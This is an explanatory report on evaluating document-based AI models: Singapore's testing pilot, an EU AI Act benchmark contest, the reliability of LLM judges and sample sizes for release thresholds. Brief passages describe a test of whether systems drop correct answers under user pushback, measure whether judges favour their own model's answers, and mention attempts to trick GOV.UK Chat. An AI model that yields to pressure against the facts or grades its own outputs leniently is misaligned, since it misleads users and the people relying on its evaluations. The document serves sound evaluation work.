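Testers used public benchmarks for only five of the applications, compared with nine for application-specific data and ten for simulated unusual cases. According to the AI Verify Foundation, they used benchmarks to check for general risks such as toxic content, but not to check answers drawn from a deployer's own documents. Public benchmarks don't contain an individual bank's price list, so they can't test whether that bank's assistant reads the list correctly.

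The organisers did not ask to see the test results, so the pilot is evidence of what firms considered worth testing, but not of how well their applications worked.

Standard Chartered tested a tool that drafts emails for its wealth managers to send to clients. One of the bank's main concerns was breaking the rules on investment advice. PwC assessed accuracy by measuring how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements. It assessed robustness by generating several drafts from the same inputs and measuring their cosine similarity, which is high when two texts have similar meanings. This can reveal a draft that goes off topic, but two emails identical except for "£200" and "£600" would probably score as very similar. None of these measures would detect an accurate email that gives forbidden advice, so that risk needs its own test.

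Tookitaki, a Singaporean company, worked with Resaro to test FinMate, an assistant that summarises alerts about possible money laundering for bank investigators. Resaro used 400 samples: 200 in English, 100 in Mandarin and 100 with realistic faults such as missing values, wrong numbers and logical inconsistencies. It extracted the names, amounts, dates and critical instructions from each summary and compared them with the correct ones. The Starter Kit's account emphasises precision, the share of extracted facts that are correct. Recall, the share of relevant facts that the summary includes, matters at least as much to an investigator. A summary could have perfect precision but omit the one suspicious transfer, which might lead the investigator to close the case.

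Changi General Hospital used past medical reports to test a tool that summarises them. It was most concerned that the tool would extract a fact incorrectly or recommend the wrong follow-up. Synapxe, which runs a public health assistant, was more concerned about content that could harm someone's wellbeing, and its tester used a points scale to rate how well the assistant blocked requests outside its policy. A test set for one of these health applications would be nearly useless for the other.

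### What the Starter Kit recommends for inaccuracy

IMDA's January 2026 guidelines, which drew on the pilot, divide tests for inaccuracy into questions inside the assistant's subject, which it should answer correctly, and questions outside it, which it should decline. For questions inside the subject, IMDA strongly encourages firms to write their own. These should include common questions and ones where an error would be serious, such as a question about a drug dose.

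If the firm has a reference answer, it should compare the assistant's answer with that. If it doesn't, it can only check whether the answer is grounded in the documents. Short answers may need only a simple comparison of words or meaning. For long ones, IMDA recommends splitting the text into claims and calculating precision and completeness. Its formula for completeness is

completeness = accurate claims in the answer ÷ claims in the expected answer

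This works only if "accurate" means "matches a claim in the expected answer". Suppose the expected answer has four claims: the rate, the allowance, the charge and the balance used. If any true claim counted as accurate, a reply that gave the rate, the allowance and two facts about the bank's history would score 100% despite omitting the charge and the balance used. Resaro's method avoids this problem by looking for each expected claim in the reply.

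IMDA also suggests that a question-answering application might prioritize precision over completeness, because users can ask again if an answer is incomplete. That is reasonable for the mortgage adviser, who will notice that the allowance is missing, but not for a customer who has never heard of the allowance and so would not know to ask about it.

Singapore has continued this work through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, which, according to the OECD's policy database, opened on 7 July 2025 and still pairs deployers with testers. One of its aims is to inform testing standards. The Starter Kit's finance example, FinMate, comes from the earlier pilot.

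### The EU AI Act challenge

The German company regenold ran a public contest in 2026 that illustrates most of these design choices. Virgolin and colleagues used 110 questions about the EU AI Act to compare five purpose-built assistants with three general-purpose baselines. One author wrote the questions, partly by editing suggestions from a language model, and another reviewed them. Of the questions, 34 were easy, 58 medium and 18 hard.

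Each question had up to five correctness criteria. For example, one question asked when a general-purpose AI model counts as having "systemic risk" and whether all the conditions must apply. A full answer had to mention high-impact capabilities, the presumption that applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission's power to designate a model, and explain that one condition is enough. In early trials, the LLM judge's assessments matched those of the question's author more closely when it used such criteria than when it compared an answer with a reference answer.

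The researchers calculated two scores for correctness:

loose score = criteria met ÷ all criteria

strict score = questions with every criterion met ÷ all questions

An answer that meets three of the four criteria on systemic risk gets credit for three in the loose score and nothing in the strict one. The loose score also gives a question with five criteria five times the weight of a question with one. References also have loose and strict scores. If the expected reference is Article 6.2, citing Article 6 is enough for the loose score but not the strict one.

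The other four scores measured brevity, unnecessary references, tone and speed. An answer twice as long as the model answer got 50% for brevity, and each second of waiting lowered the speed score by one percentage point. The overall score was the geometric mean of all eight (the eighth root of their product), so a zero on any of them would make the overall score zero.

Regenold approached about 50 companies, university labs and individuals, and five agreed to take part. Those five received three sample questions but none of the 110. Two of the three baselines used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, one with web search and one with a basic document search that supplied five excerpts from the Act. The third was an unnamed model from early 2025 with built-in search. The overall scores below are geometric means of the eight published scores for the contest's simpler mode.

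| Assistant | Overall | Strict correctness | Strict correctness after pushback | Strict references | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharos Labs | 91.7 | 89.1% | 86.4% | 93.9% | 83.1% |
| Ansvar AI | 86.6 | 90.3% | 87.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| GPT-5.5 with document search (baseline) | 84.2 | 89.4% | 89.1% | 90.5% | 67.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with web search (baseline) | 82.6 | 89.1% | 84.8% | 89.7% | 67.9% |
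| Antifragile AI | 75.8 | 81.2% | 80.0% | 70.8% | 51.9% |
| Model with built-in search (baseline) | 70.7 | 70.9% | 76.7% | 53.6% | 51.1% |
| Anonymous company | 64.9 | 80.6% | 85.2% | 67.7% | 39.6% |
| Anonymous university lab | 61.4 | 62.7% | 61.8% | 66.0% | 74.1% |

Only Pharos Labs and Ansvar AI beat every baseline overall, so a buyer can't assume a specialist product will do better than a general one. Contestants could ask for anonymity after seeing their results, and the two with the lowest scores are anonymous. Five volunteers out of about 50 are a poor sample of the market.

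Much of the two winners' lead comes from brief answers and sparing citations. On strict correctness, they were within about one question of GPT-5.5 with document search. If a firm counts only the four correctness scores for answers and references, Ansvar AI leads with 94.9, and Pharos Labs and the GPT-5.5 baseline tie at 93.4. A lawyer who has to defend every reference might prefer this ranking, while someone who needs a quick answer during a meeting might prefer the original.

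Tone didn't distinguish the systems, since 99.2% of tone judgements were passes. The weakest assistants sounded as professional as the best, so users can't rely on tone to spot a poor answer.

### Simulated pushback

The contest's harder mode tested whether a long conversation and an unhappy user would make a system abandon a right answer. Each system received a fixed conversation of nine questions and answers, then the test question. After the system answered, a simulated user replied, "I don't think this is correct. Perhaps your answer contains hallucinations", and asked again, and only the second answer counted.

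The overall scores of the best two systems hardly changed, while the model with built-in search gained about five points. Strict correctness, which requires meeting every criterion, changed more. Pharos Labs achieved it on about three fewer questions and GPT-5.5 with web search on about five fewer, while the model with built-in search achieved it on about six more. The researchers suggest that the challenge gave weaker systems a chance to correct poor answers.

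The two effects can cancel out in a single score. A clearer test would mark both answers and report how many changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right. The challenge was also vague. A mortgage customer is more likely to write, "My broker told me it would be free", so a bank should test specific, mistaken objections like that.

### A reliable judge with disputed criteria

An LLM judge, GPT-5.4, graded each answer three times for correctness and tone. After the contest, a person reviewed 50 of its judgements, about half of them from cases where the judge had failed an answer every time or given it mixed grades. The reviewer agreed with all 50. In two of the cases, the judge had given two passes and one fail, and the sample included a pass. If the sample had included the fail in both cases instead, agreement would have been 48 out of 50.

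This is good evidence that the judge applied the criteria as a person would. But the judge's instructions told it never to question them, so the check couldn't reveal a bad criterion. The question that systems failed most often asks whether an AI system that structures or deduplicates information, for a use listed in the Act's Annex III, is considered high-risk. The criterion demands a clear "no", and "not necessarily" is a fail. The systems failed 45 of 48 judgements on this question and 43 of 48 on a similar one. (The paper's text sometimes refers to seven systems and 42 judgements, but its tables cover eight.)

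The researchers accept that these failures may partly reflect the author's preference. The hedge also has some legal basis. According to one of the prepared answers in the harder mode's conversation, the exemption for narrow tasks does not apply if the system profiles people. "Not necessarily" may therefore be the more accurate answer when the question doesn't mention profiling. A manager who wants a decision might still find it unhelpful. If so, a better criterion would require the answer "no, unless it profiles people".

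Other common failures were more clearly due to errors in the systems' answers. One question described a contractor that adapts a supplier's AI system and runs it under its own brand. The tested systems usually omitted the duties of organisations that use such a system. When nearly every system fails a question, testers should review the criterion before attributing the failure to the systems.

The design also passes an answer that contains an invented claim, as long as the answer meets every criterion. It doesn't measure groundedness, because that would have required contestants to reveal what their searches returned, which many developers treat as a trade secret. A bank that buys an assistant can use the contract to require access to the retrieved passages.

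### Shared benchmarks and private tests

The main argument for shared benchmarks is that they make it possible to compare suppliers. Every contestant in regenold's challenge got the same unseen questions and the same judge, so none could choose a test that suited it. Private results are much harder to compare, which is why Yifan Jia of the testing company AIDX, writing in the AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?*, calls for standard ways to assess accuracy and safety. Outsiders can also find mistakes in a published benchmark, as they did with the airline tasks in τ-bench.

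The argument for private tests is that they are more relevant to the work an assistant does. A public ranking may not hold for a bank's own questions, as the comparison by Katerenchuk and colleagues showed. Shared benchmarks also go out of date for everyone at once. The challenge used the AI Act as it stood on 1 May 2026, but amendments came into force on 27 July, while testing was still under way. An assistant that gave the current law could therefore have lost marks. Because regenold has now released the benchmark, developers can also tune their products to its questions.

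Private tests have their own weaknesses. The people who build a product may write questions that suit it, and outsiders can't check results such as Thomson Reuters' claim of 90% accuracy without seeing the questions.

A firm can get most of the benefit of both shared and private tests by sharing the method and keeping the questions private. Several banks could agree on what counts as a complete answer, how to score omissions and which scenarios to include, and each could then write questions about its own products. Their results still wouldn't be strictly comparable, because one bank's questions might be harder. To measure that difference, the banks could add a small common set of questions about rules that apply to them all, and replace it regularly. For the mortgage bank, a public benchmark is useful for narrowing ten suppliers to three, but the final choice should depend on questions its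 own customers will ask about its charges.

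## How far automated and human graders can be trusted

Every test result depends on a grader, the person or software that decides whether an answer is wrong. Suppose the mortgage bank's LLM judge flags 6% of the assistant's answers. The real error rate could be higher or lower, because the judge misses some wrong answers and flags some sound ones. The bank has to measure how often the judge makes each kind of mistake before it can use the 6%, and it has to check its human graders the same way.

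### Sensitivity, specificity and kappa

For a grader that either passes or flags each answer, the two basic measures are:

sensitivity = wrong answers flagged ÷ all wrong answers

specificity = sound answers passed ÷ all sound answers

Some papers swap the meanings of sensitivity and specificity because they treat a correct answer, rather than a wrong one, as the thing to detect. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 grades 10,000 answers, of which 2% are wrong.

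| | Wrong answers | Sound answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 294 | 454 |
| Passed | 40 | 9,506 | 9,546 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 160 of the 454 flagged answers, about 35%, are wrong. As with the finance filters, there are many false alarms when most answers are sound.

The judge's verdict is right for 96.7% of the answers, but a judge that passed everything would be right for 98%. Cohen's kappa allows for this by subtracting the agreement that would arise by chance:

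kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the judge flagged 4.54% of the answers at random, it would be right for 0.0454 × 0.02 + 0.9546 × 0.98 = 93.64% of them. The judge's kappa is therefore (0.9666 − 0.9364) ÷ (1 − 0.9364), or about 0.47, compared with 0 for the judge that passes everything.

Kappa also depends on the share of wrong answers in the test set. If half the answers were wrong, the same judge would have a kappa of 0.77. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a study of legal search, recommends Gwet's AC2 instead when most answers fall into one category. But in the mortgage example, the judge that passes everything scores higher on the simplest form of AC2 (0.98) than the useful judge does (0.96).

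Sensitivity and specificity are more useful, because they let the bank predict how well a judge will grade the bank's answers. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with two of the paper's authors on answers about statutes. Cheng and colleagues compared human raters with a judge that looks for contradictions in answers about images. In both tests about 28% of the answers were wrong. The last column shows what would happen if only 2% were wrong.

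| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that were right | Flags that would be right at 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about statutes | 96.8% | 85.0% | 72% | 12% |
| Answers about images | 78.3% | 82.3% | 63% | 8% |

### Correcting the flagged rate

The flagged rate mixes real errors with false alarms:

flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

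true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge that flags 6% of the mortgage answers, this is (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.77, or about 3.9%.

The correction matters most when the flagged rate is low. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to a GPT-5.4 judge that decided whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so the correction lowers a raw rate of 5% to 2.1% but hardly changes a raw rate of 20%.

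When the flagged rate is low, the corrected rate is also sensitive to small errors in the judge's estimated specificity. If the mortgage judge's specificity is 0.96, the corrected rate is 2.6%, and if it is 0.98, the rate is 5.1%. To estimate specificity to within one percentage point, the bank would need people to grade about 1,100 sound answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of its examples, with a weaker judge, about 200 human-graded answers produce an interval ten percentage points wide, which would be useless for an error rate near 4%.

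The formula can give a negative rate. If the judge flags 2% of answers but is expected to wrongly flag 3% of sound ones, the result is −1.3%. The cause is either chance or a change in the judge's error rates since the bank measured them.

The correction fails when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is close to zero, because the judge then flags wrong answers about as often as sound ones. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case at their company, which makes an ordering assistant for cafés and restaurants. In 100 conversations, human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the automated release gate flagged none. No formula can recover an error rate from a gate that never flags anything. The LLM judge had detected many such problems, though. In a larger set of conversations, it described a fault in the order or its confirmation 114 times, but filed 113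 of these under "brand voice" because its form had no category for them. The gate didn't use the form and failed a conversation only if the software crashed or broke a fixed rule. Planting a few known errors would have quickly shown that the gate was missing them.

An automated judge's error rates can differ from one assistant to another. To save on human grading, a bank might measure its judge's error rates on one assistant's answers and use them to correct another assistant's scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this shortcut with two small models on biology exam questions. For one judge, sensitivity + specificity − 1 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. In the worst case, the borrowed rates led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Anyone comparing two assistants should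 therefore have people grade a sample of each one's answers.

### Combining human and automated grades

A bank with a human-graded sample could also ignore the judge and report the error rate the human graders found. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge's corrected estimate is more precise than that rate. If 2% of answers are wrong and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 98%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison of chatbots, was accurate enough, although one was on an easier benchmark.

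*Prediction-powered inference* uses both sets of grades and treats the human ones as the standard. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method, which for an error rate comes down to:

estimate = human rate in the sample + w × (flagged rate elsewhere − flagged rate in the sample)

Here w is the weight given to the judge. Suppose mortgage specialists grade 1,000 answers and find 3.5% wrong. The judge flags 5.2% of those answers and 6% of 20,000 others, so the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. With w = 0.5, the estimate is 3.5% + 0.5 × (6% − 5.2%) = 3.9%.

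A biased judge doesn't bias the estimate, because if it flags too many answers, it does so in both groups and the excess cancels out. This works for any fixed weight, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, but a poorly chosen weight makes the estimate less precise. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) chooses the weight from the data, so that a poor judge has little effect on the estimate.

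The table shows the effect for the judge in the first example, assuming 2% of answers are wrong and the supply of automated grades is unlimited.

| Method | What 1,000 human grades are worth |
|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 1,000 |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | about 370 |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | about 600 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight (0.35) | about 1,370 |

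Trusting this judge fully is worse than not using it, but weighting it properly reduces the human grading needed by about a quarter. The reduction is modest because errors are rare and most flags are false alarms, so a judge with fewer false alarms would save more grading.

Lee and colleagues show that the older correction stays unbiased if the assistant's error rate changes, as long as the judge's own error rates don't. This gives it one advantage over prediction-powered inference, which needs a human-graded sample from the same stream of answers being evaluated and so can't reuse last year's sample.

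### The TREC comparisons

The largest comparisons of human and automated grading of citations come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their systems on the same questions and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) supplies human assessors. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared these assessors with GPT-4o on 45 systems. Each grader decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to the sentence that cited it.

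GPT-4o and the human graders gave the same label to 56% of the 6,742 sentences that people graded from scratch. Corrected for chance agreement, that is a kappa of about 0.33. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support for 18% of the sentences, compared with 35% for the human graders. But GPT-4o and the human graders ranked the systems similarly by average grade, with a rank correlation above 0.79.

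Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B. They call it a reliable substitute for people when ranking systems, though noisier on single topics. However, their published scores show that the model can differ widely from human graders on an individual system. It gave one system a support score of 82%, compared with 78% from people, and another 79%, compared with 48%, which lifted the second from 17th place to sixth. These gaps differ too much for a single leniency correction to fix both scores.

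An automated judge can also achieve a high rank correlation with humans mostly by telling good systems from terrible ones. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) cites Clarke and Dietz's analysis of automated grading in an earlier comparison of search systems. Across 75 systems, the correlation with human rankings was 0.89, but among the top 20 it was 0.51. An automated judge is therefore more useful for ruling out weak suppliers than for choosing among the best.

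### Judges in medicine and in policy questions

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies. In the 13 that reported comparable figures, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.66 to 0.96, with a median of 0.83. Like other agreement figures, these don't show how many dangerous answers the judges missed.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) instead reports a kappa of 0.649 between six medical experts and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all grading answers against reference answers. The experts paid attention to clinically relevant errors, while DeepSeek relied more on shared wording with the reference and often missed errors of context. This weakness is worrying for a bank too, because "2% of the £30,000" shares most of its words with "2% of the £10,000".

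Human and automated graders can give similar average scores yet disagree about individual answers. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) tested an assistant that answers students' questions about deferral policy. On a scale from 0 to 2, people gave its answers an average of 1.63 for groundedness and GPT-5.4 gave them 1.67, but agreement on individual answers, measured by kappa, was only 0.40. For correctness, the averages were 1.24 and 1.44, and kappa was 0.14. Such a grader might be good enough to track an average from month to month, but not to decide which answers to block.

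Giving a judge better material may be the cheapest way to improve it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what three judges saw on seven benchmarks. The material mattered more than the choice of judge, although the judges' prices differed at least tenfold. A system's answers got worse when it revised them using feedback from a judge that had not seen the material the answers had to follow. A judge of the £200 answer needs to see the free allowance, the customer's balance and the bank's criteria.

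### Favouritism and length

A judge might favour answers from its own model, but this is hard to measure because those answers may really be better. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) avoids the problem by having several judges grade the same answer.

1. They changed one fact in every passage that stated it. In one example, a 48% rise in attendance at women's basketball games became 35%.
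2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered questions from the altered passages.
3. The same three models graded every answer against the original passages, without knowing what had changed.

The judges caught 78% to 91% of the answers that adopted the false fact, depending on which judge graded which model. On average, a judge was 0.5 percentage points less likely to catch an error in its own model's answer than the other two judges were, a difference that could easily be chance (confidence interval −2.7 to +1.7). This is reassuring for checks against a document, where the judge looks for a definite fact, but it is weak evidence about ratings of style or helpfulness, which depend more on taste.

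The judges caught 67% of the answers that gave both the true and the false value, compared with 85% of those that gave the false value alone. A bank should therefore test its judge on replies that mention both £200 and £600.

Li and colleagues also list grader preferences for longer answers, for fluent but weak reasoning and for whichever answer comes first in a pair. They suggest shuffling the order, hiding which model wrote each answer and controlling length. A bank can measure the effect of length by adding two harmless sentences to a set of graded answers and grading them again. Regrading the original answers as well shows how much of any change in the pass rate is random variation rather than an effect of the padding.

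### What repeated grading and panels can fix

Repeated grading reduces random mistakes. Suppose three judges each have a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, make their mistakes independently, and decide by majority. The panel's sensitivity rises to about 0.90 and its specificity to 0.997. If 2% of answers are wrong, 87% of the panel's flags would be correct, compared with 35% for a single judge.

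If all three judges make the same mistakes, the panel is no better than one of them. Judges on real panels share some mistakes but not all, and running the same model three times is likely to help less than using three different ones. Even different models can share mistakes. When Thakur and colleagues had Llama 3.1 405B grade 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST assessors disagreed, it agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with the assessors.

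In Li and colleagues' review, a three-judge panel reached agreement of 0.90 with experts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports gains of up to 15% from panels and only small gains from longer reasoning. However, it measures how consistent the verdicts are, and a panel's consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

More judges or repeated grading can't make up for a missing document or a bad criterion. The judge in the EU AI Act challenge graded every answer three times, but this didn't settle whether "not necessarily" should have counted as a fail. FACTS Grounding averages scores from different companies' judges to reduce favouritism, but averaging can't catch errors they all miss.

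A panel's voting rule also matters. If one vote out of three is enough to flag an answer, the independent panel catches 99% of errors but wrongly flags almost 9% of sound answers. A hospital might use this rule for questions about drug doses, where a pharmacist can check every flagged answer, and require a majority vote for questions about visiting hours.

### Errors by human graders

All these calculations treat human grades as correct, but people make mistakes too. An independent person who graded the 537 disputed TREC sentences agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original assessor about a third of the time. The sample contains only disagreements, so these figures don't measure the assessors' overall reliability, but they do show that GPT-4o's grade was not always the wrong one. Some assessors had missed statements in the middle of a passage. Others had apparently marked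 a sentence as supported because they remembered the fact, although the passage didn't contain it.

Small human error rates can make an accurate automated judge look inaccurate. Suppose specialists catch all 200 wrong answers in 10,000 but also mark 1% of the 9,800 sound ones as wrong, for a total of 298 reported errors. A perfect judge would flag only the 200 real ones, so its sensitivity measured against their grades would be 67%. Before concluding that the judge is inaccurate, the bank should have a second specialist regrade the disputed answers without seeing either verdict.

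Some disagreement between experts is legitimate. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) notes that their verdicts can differ because of their background and expertise. One judge in Li and colleagues' review scored 0.83 when matching any one expert was enough, but 0.51 against the experts' majority verdict. If two mortgage specialists disagree about whether an answer must mention emergency savings, a vote hides the fact that the criterion is unclear. They should decide what it requires and rewrite it.

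People may also defer to a system that is usually right. *Another potential AI problem* (Crosman, 2026) reports that bank leaders are starting to worry about bored staff missing AI errors. In the TREC comparison, assessors agreed with GPT-4o's label 72% of the time when they could see it and 56% when they could not. The two conditions covered different topics, and some of the labels may have corrected human mistakes, so deference probably accounts for only part of the difference. Assessors who saw the label still overruled it at times. In about 6% of cases under both conditions, assessors found no support where GPT-4o had found full support.

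Hiding the judge's verdict until the expert has recorded their own prevents this deference. Planted answers with known errors can reveal fatigue, particularly if the bank compares how many each grader catches in the first and last hours of a shift. The Polish medical study included 15 control items in each expert's set of 200.

### Dividing the work between people and software

The case for having only experts grade high-stakes answers is that they know which errors matter. An automated judge may pass an answer about two medicines because it resembles the reference, when a pharmacist would see that the patient's kidney disease changes the advice. Nobody reads the answers that the judge passes, so the wrong ones among them go unnoticed. And if the expert's opinion defines what counts as correct, a judge can only approximate it.

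The objection is that experts can read only a small share of the answers. Suppose the bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers a month and an expert needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take more than 50 full-time staff. If 2% of answers are wrong and the experts read 500 at random, they will find about ten errors, and they have only a 39% chance of seeing a fault that affects one answer in 1,000. If they instead read 500 answers flagged by the judge in the first example, they will find about 176 errors.

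But reading only flagged answers can't reveal what the judge misses. The bank needs a random sample of the passed answers as well, and can then combine the two:

true rate = share flagged × share of flags confirmed + share passed × share of passes found wrong

With the first example's figures, this is 4.54% × 35.2% + 95.46% × 0.42% = 2%. The sample of passed answers has to be large, because only about one in 240 is wrong. Checking the judge with planted errors takes less work, but it tests only whether the judge catches the kinds of error someone thought to plant.

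Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) refine this division in *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*. Their method chooses among cheap and expensive automated graders for each item and sends more items to people where the automated grades are least certain. The firm has to record each answer's chance of being selected for human grading and weight the results accordingly, so that an answer with a 10% chance counts as ten. Without the weights, difficult cases would be overrepresented and make the assistant look worse than it is.

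Human graders have less to do if they settle only the disagreements between two automated graders. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026), a study of medical image questions, compared an LLM judge with a simple text comparison, and the two agreed on 97.9% of 128,613 grades. A person who was not a clinician checked 150 of the 2,682 disagreements and sided with the judge in 91.3% of those checked. The paper therefore estimates the judge's error rate at 0.18%, which assumes that the two graders are right whenever they agree. That is reasonable for the multiple-choice and other short answers in the comparison, but it would be unsafe to assume for free-form medical advice.

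The mortgage bank should divide grading between code, an LLM judge and specialists according to the harm an error can do. Code can check the £200 figure, and the LLM judge can screen every routine answer. Specialists should write the criteria, check a share of the answers the judge flags and a random sample of those it passes, and read every test answer to customers who can't meet their payments. These customers' questions are only 2% of the bank's total, so specialists can check a far larger share of them than of the rest.

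## Sample sizes, acceptable error rates and checks after release

Suppose the mortgage bank's specialists grade 400 of the assistant's answers and find 12 wrong, an error rate of 3%. The bank wants to know the true error rate across all the questions its customers might ask. The sample gives only a range for that rate, because a different 400 answers would probably have contained a different number of errors.

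### The range around an error rate

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the usual calculation. If a share p of n independent answers is wrong,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

95% confidence interval = p ± 1.96 × standard error

For 12 errors in 400 answers, the standard error is 0.85 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3% to 4.7%. If the bank repeated the test many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true error rate. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many answers.

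The formula is unreliable when errors are rare. If the specialists find no errors, it gives an interval from 0% to 0%, which implies that the assistant is never wrong. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports that in simulated tests of 100 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. The simulations covered every level of accuracy, and the formula does worse when the assistant is highly accurate. If 1% of answers are wrong, a 100-question test has a 37% chance of finding no errors. The paper recommends the Wilson interval, which still works near zero, or a Bayesian one. For the 12 errors in 400, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 5.2%.

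A test with no failures has a simpler formula, the rule of three. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients without seeing a particular complication.

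| Answers tested, all correct | Upper 95% limit on the error rate | Errors in a million answers at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

*The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) points out that people have wrongly taken 3 as a reasonable upper limit for the number of future events. If the true error rate is 1%, the next 300 answers will contain more than three errors about 35% of the time.

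The limit is also a poor best guess of the error rate. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that using it in later decisions to be cautious can backfire. If staff get 0.7% of answers wrong, a bank that treats 1% as the assistant's error rate would keep using staff instead of the assistant, although rates well below 1% fit 300 correct answers with no errors better. By their reasoning, the bank should also use what it already knows, such as the previous version's error rate.

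These limits assume that the grader catches every error. With a grader that catches 80%, the limit after 300 apparently correct answers rises to 1.25%. The limits also assume that future questions resemble the tested ones. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant for questions about public services, blocked all 508 attempts to trick it into harmful or inappropriate replies during two pilots, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The rule of three would put the limit at 0.6%, but attackers change their methods when one fails, so that figure is a poor guide to next year's attempts.

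### Rewordings and averages

Tests are independent if the result of one gives no information about the next. Suppose the bank's 300 correct answers cover ten facts about its mortgages, each asked in 30 ways. If the search finds the right passage for a fact, the assistant will probably answer most of the 30 wordings correctly. In the extreme case, where all 30 succeed or fail together, the bank has effectively run only ten tests, and the upper limit on the error rate is 26%.

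Most test sets fall in between. Miller measures the effect with a clustered standard error, which accounts for related questions that are answered right or wrong together. MGSM has 2,500 school mathematics questions, with each problem repeated in several languages. Its clustered standard error was 1.88 times the ordinary one, so its questions gave only about as much precision as 700 independent ones. For DROP, which asks several questions about each passage, the ratio was just over 3, so nine questions gave about as much precision as one independent question.

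The correction doesn't help when a test finds no errors, because the clustered formula also gives zero. It is safer for the bank to count facts instead of wordings. By that count, the Egyptian banking test had 22 questions rather than 210. Rewordings still show whether the assistant can handle customers' language, but they reveal little about facts the test omits.

Asking the same question repeatedly also reduces uncertainty only up to a point. In Miller's worked example, answering each question four times halves the variance (the square of the standard error), but no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

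An average can also hide a scenario in which the assistant often fails. A random sample of 300 questions would include only about six from customers who can't meet their payments. Even if all 300 answers are right, the upper limit on the error rate for that scenario is 39%. Bowyer and colleagues advise treating each sub-task separately, which for the bank means setting a sample size for every scenario that could cause serious harm.

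### Choosing a release threshold

A release threshold is the result a system must reach before the firm may use it. IMDA's guidelines reject a universal threshold because a medical diagnosis tool needs more accuracy than a general enquiry service. They tell each organisation to set its own threshold before testing. A firm that sees the results first can easily persuade itself that they are good enough.

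The mortgage bank might set these separate limits for different kinds of error, because a single limit would treat a wrong opening time as seriously as a wrong repayment charge. Each limit would apply to the questions on which that kind of error could occur.

| Severity | Example | Highest acceptable rate | Correct answers needed, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Tells a customer in arrears to ignore the bank's letters | 0.1% | about 3,000 |
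| Serious | Gives a charge of £600 instead of £200 | 1% | about 300 |
| Minor | Gives a branch's old opening hours | 5% | about 60 |

Each limit on the error rate needs a reason. If a bank's assistant gets 28,000 questions a month about repayment charges, a 1% limit would allow 280 wrong figures. If each figure was off by £400, the errors would total £112,000 a month. If the bank would not accept that, the limit is too high.

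The bank also has to decide what to do if the test finds an error. Requiring zero errors keeps the test short but rejects many good systems. Passing any of the three tests in the table establishes, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is no more than 1%.

| Errors allowed | Questions needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
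| 3 | 773 | 46% |

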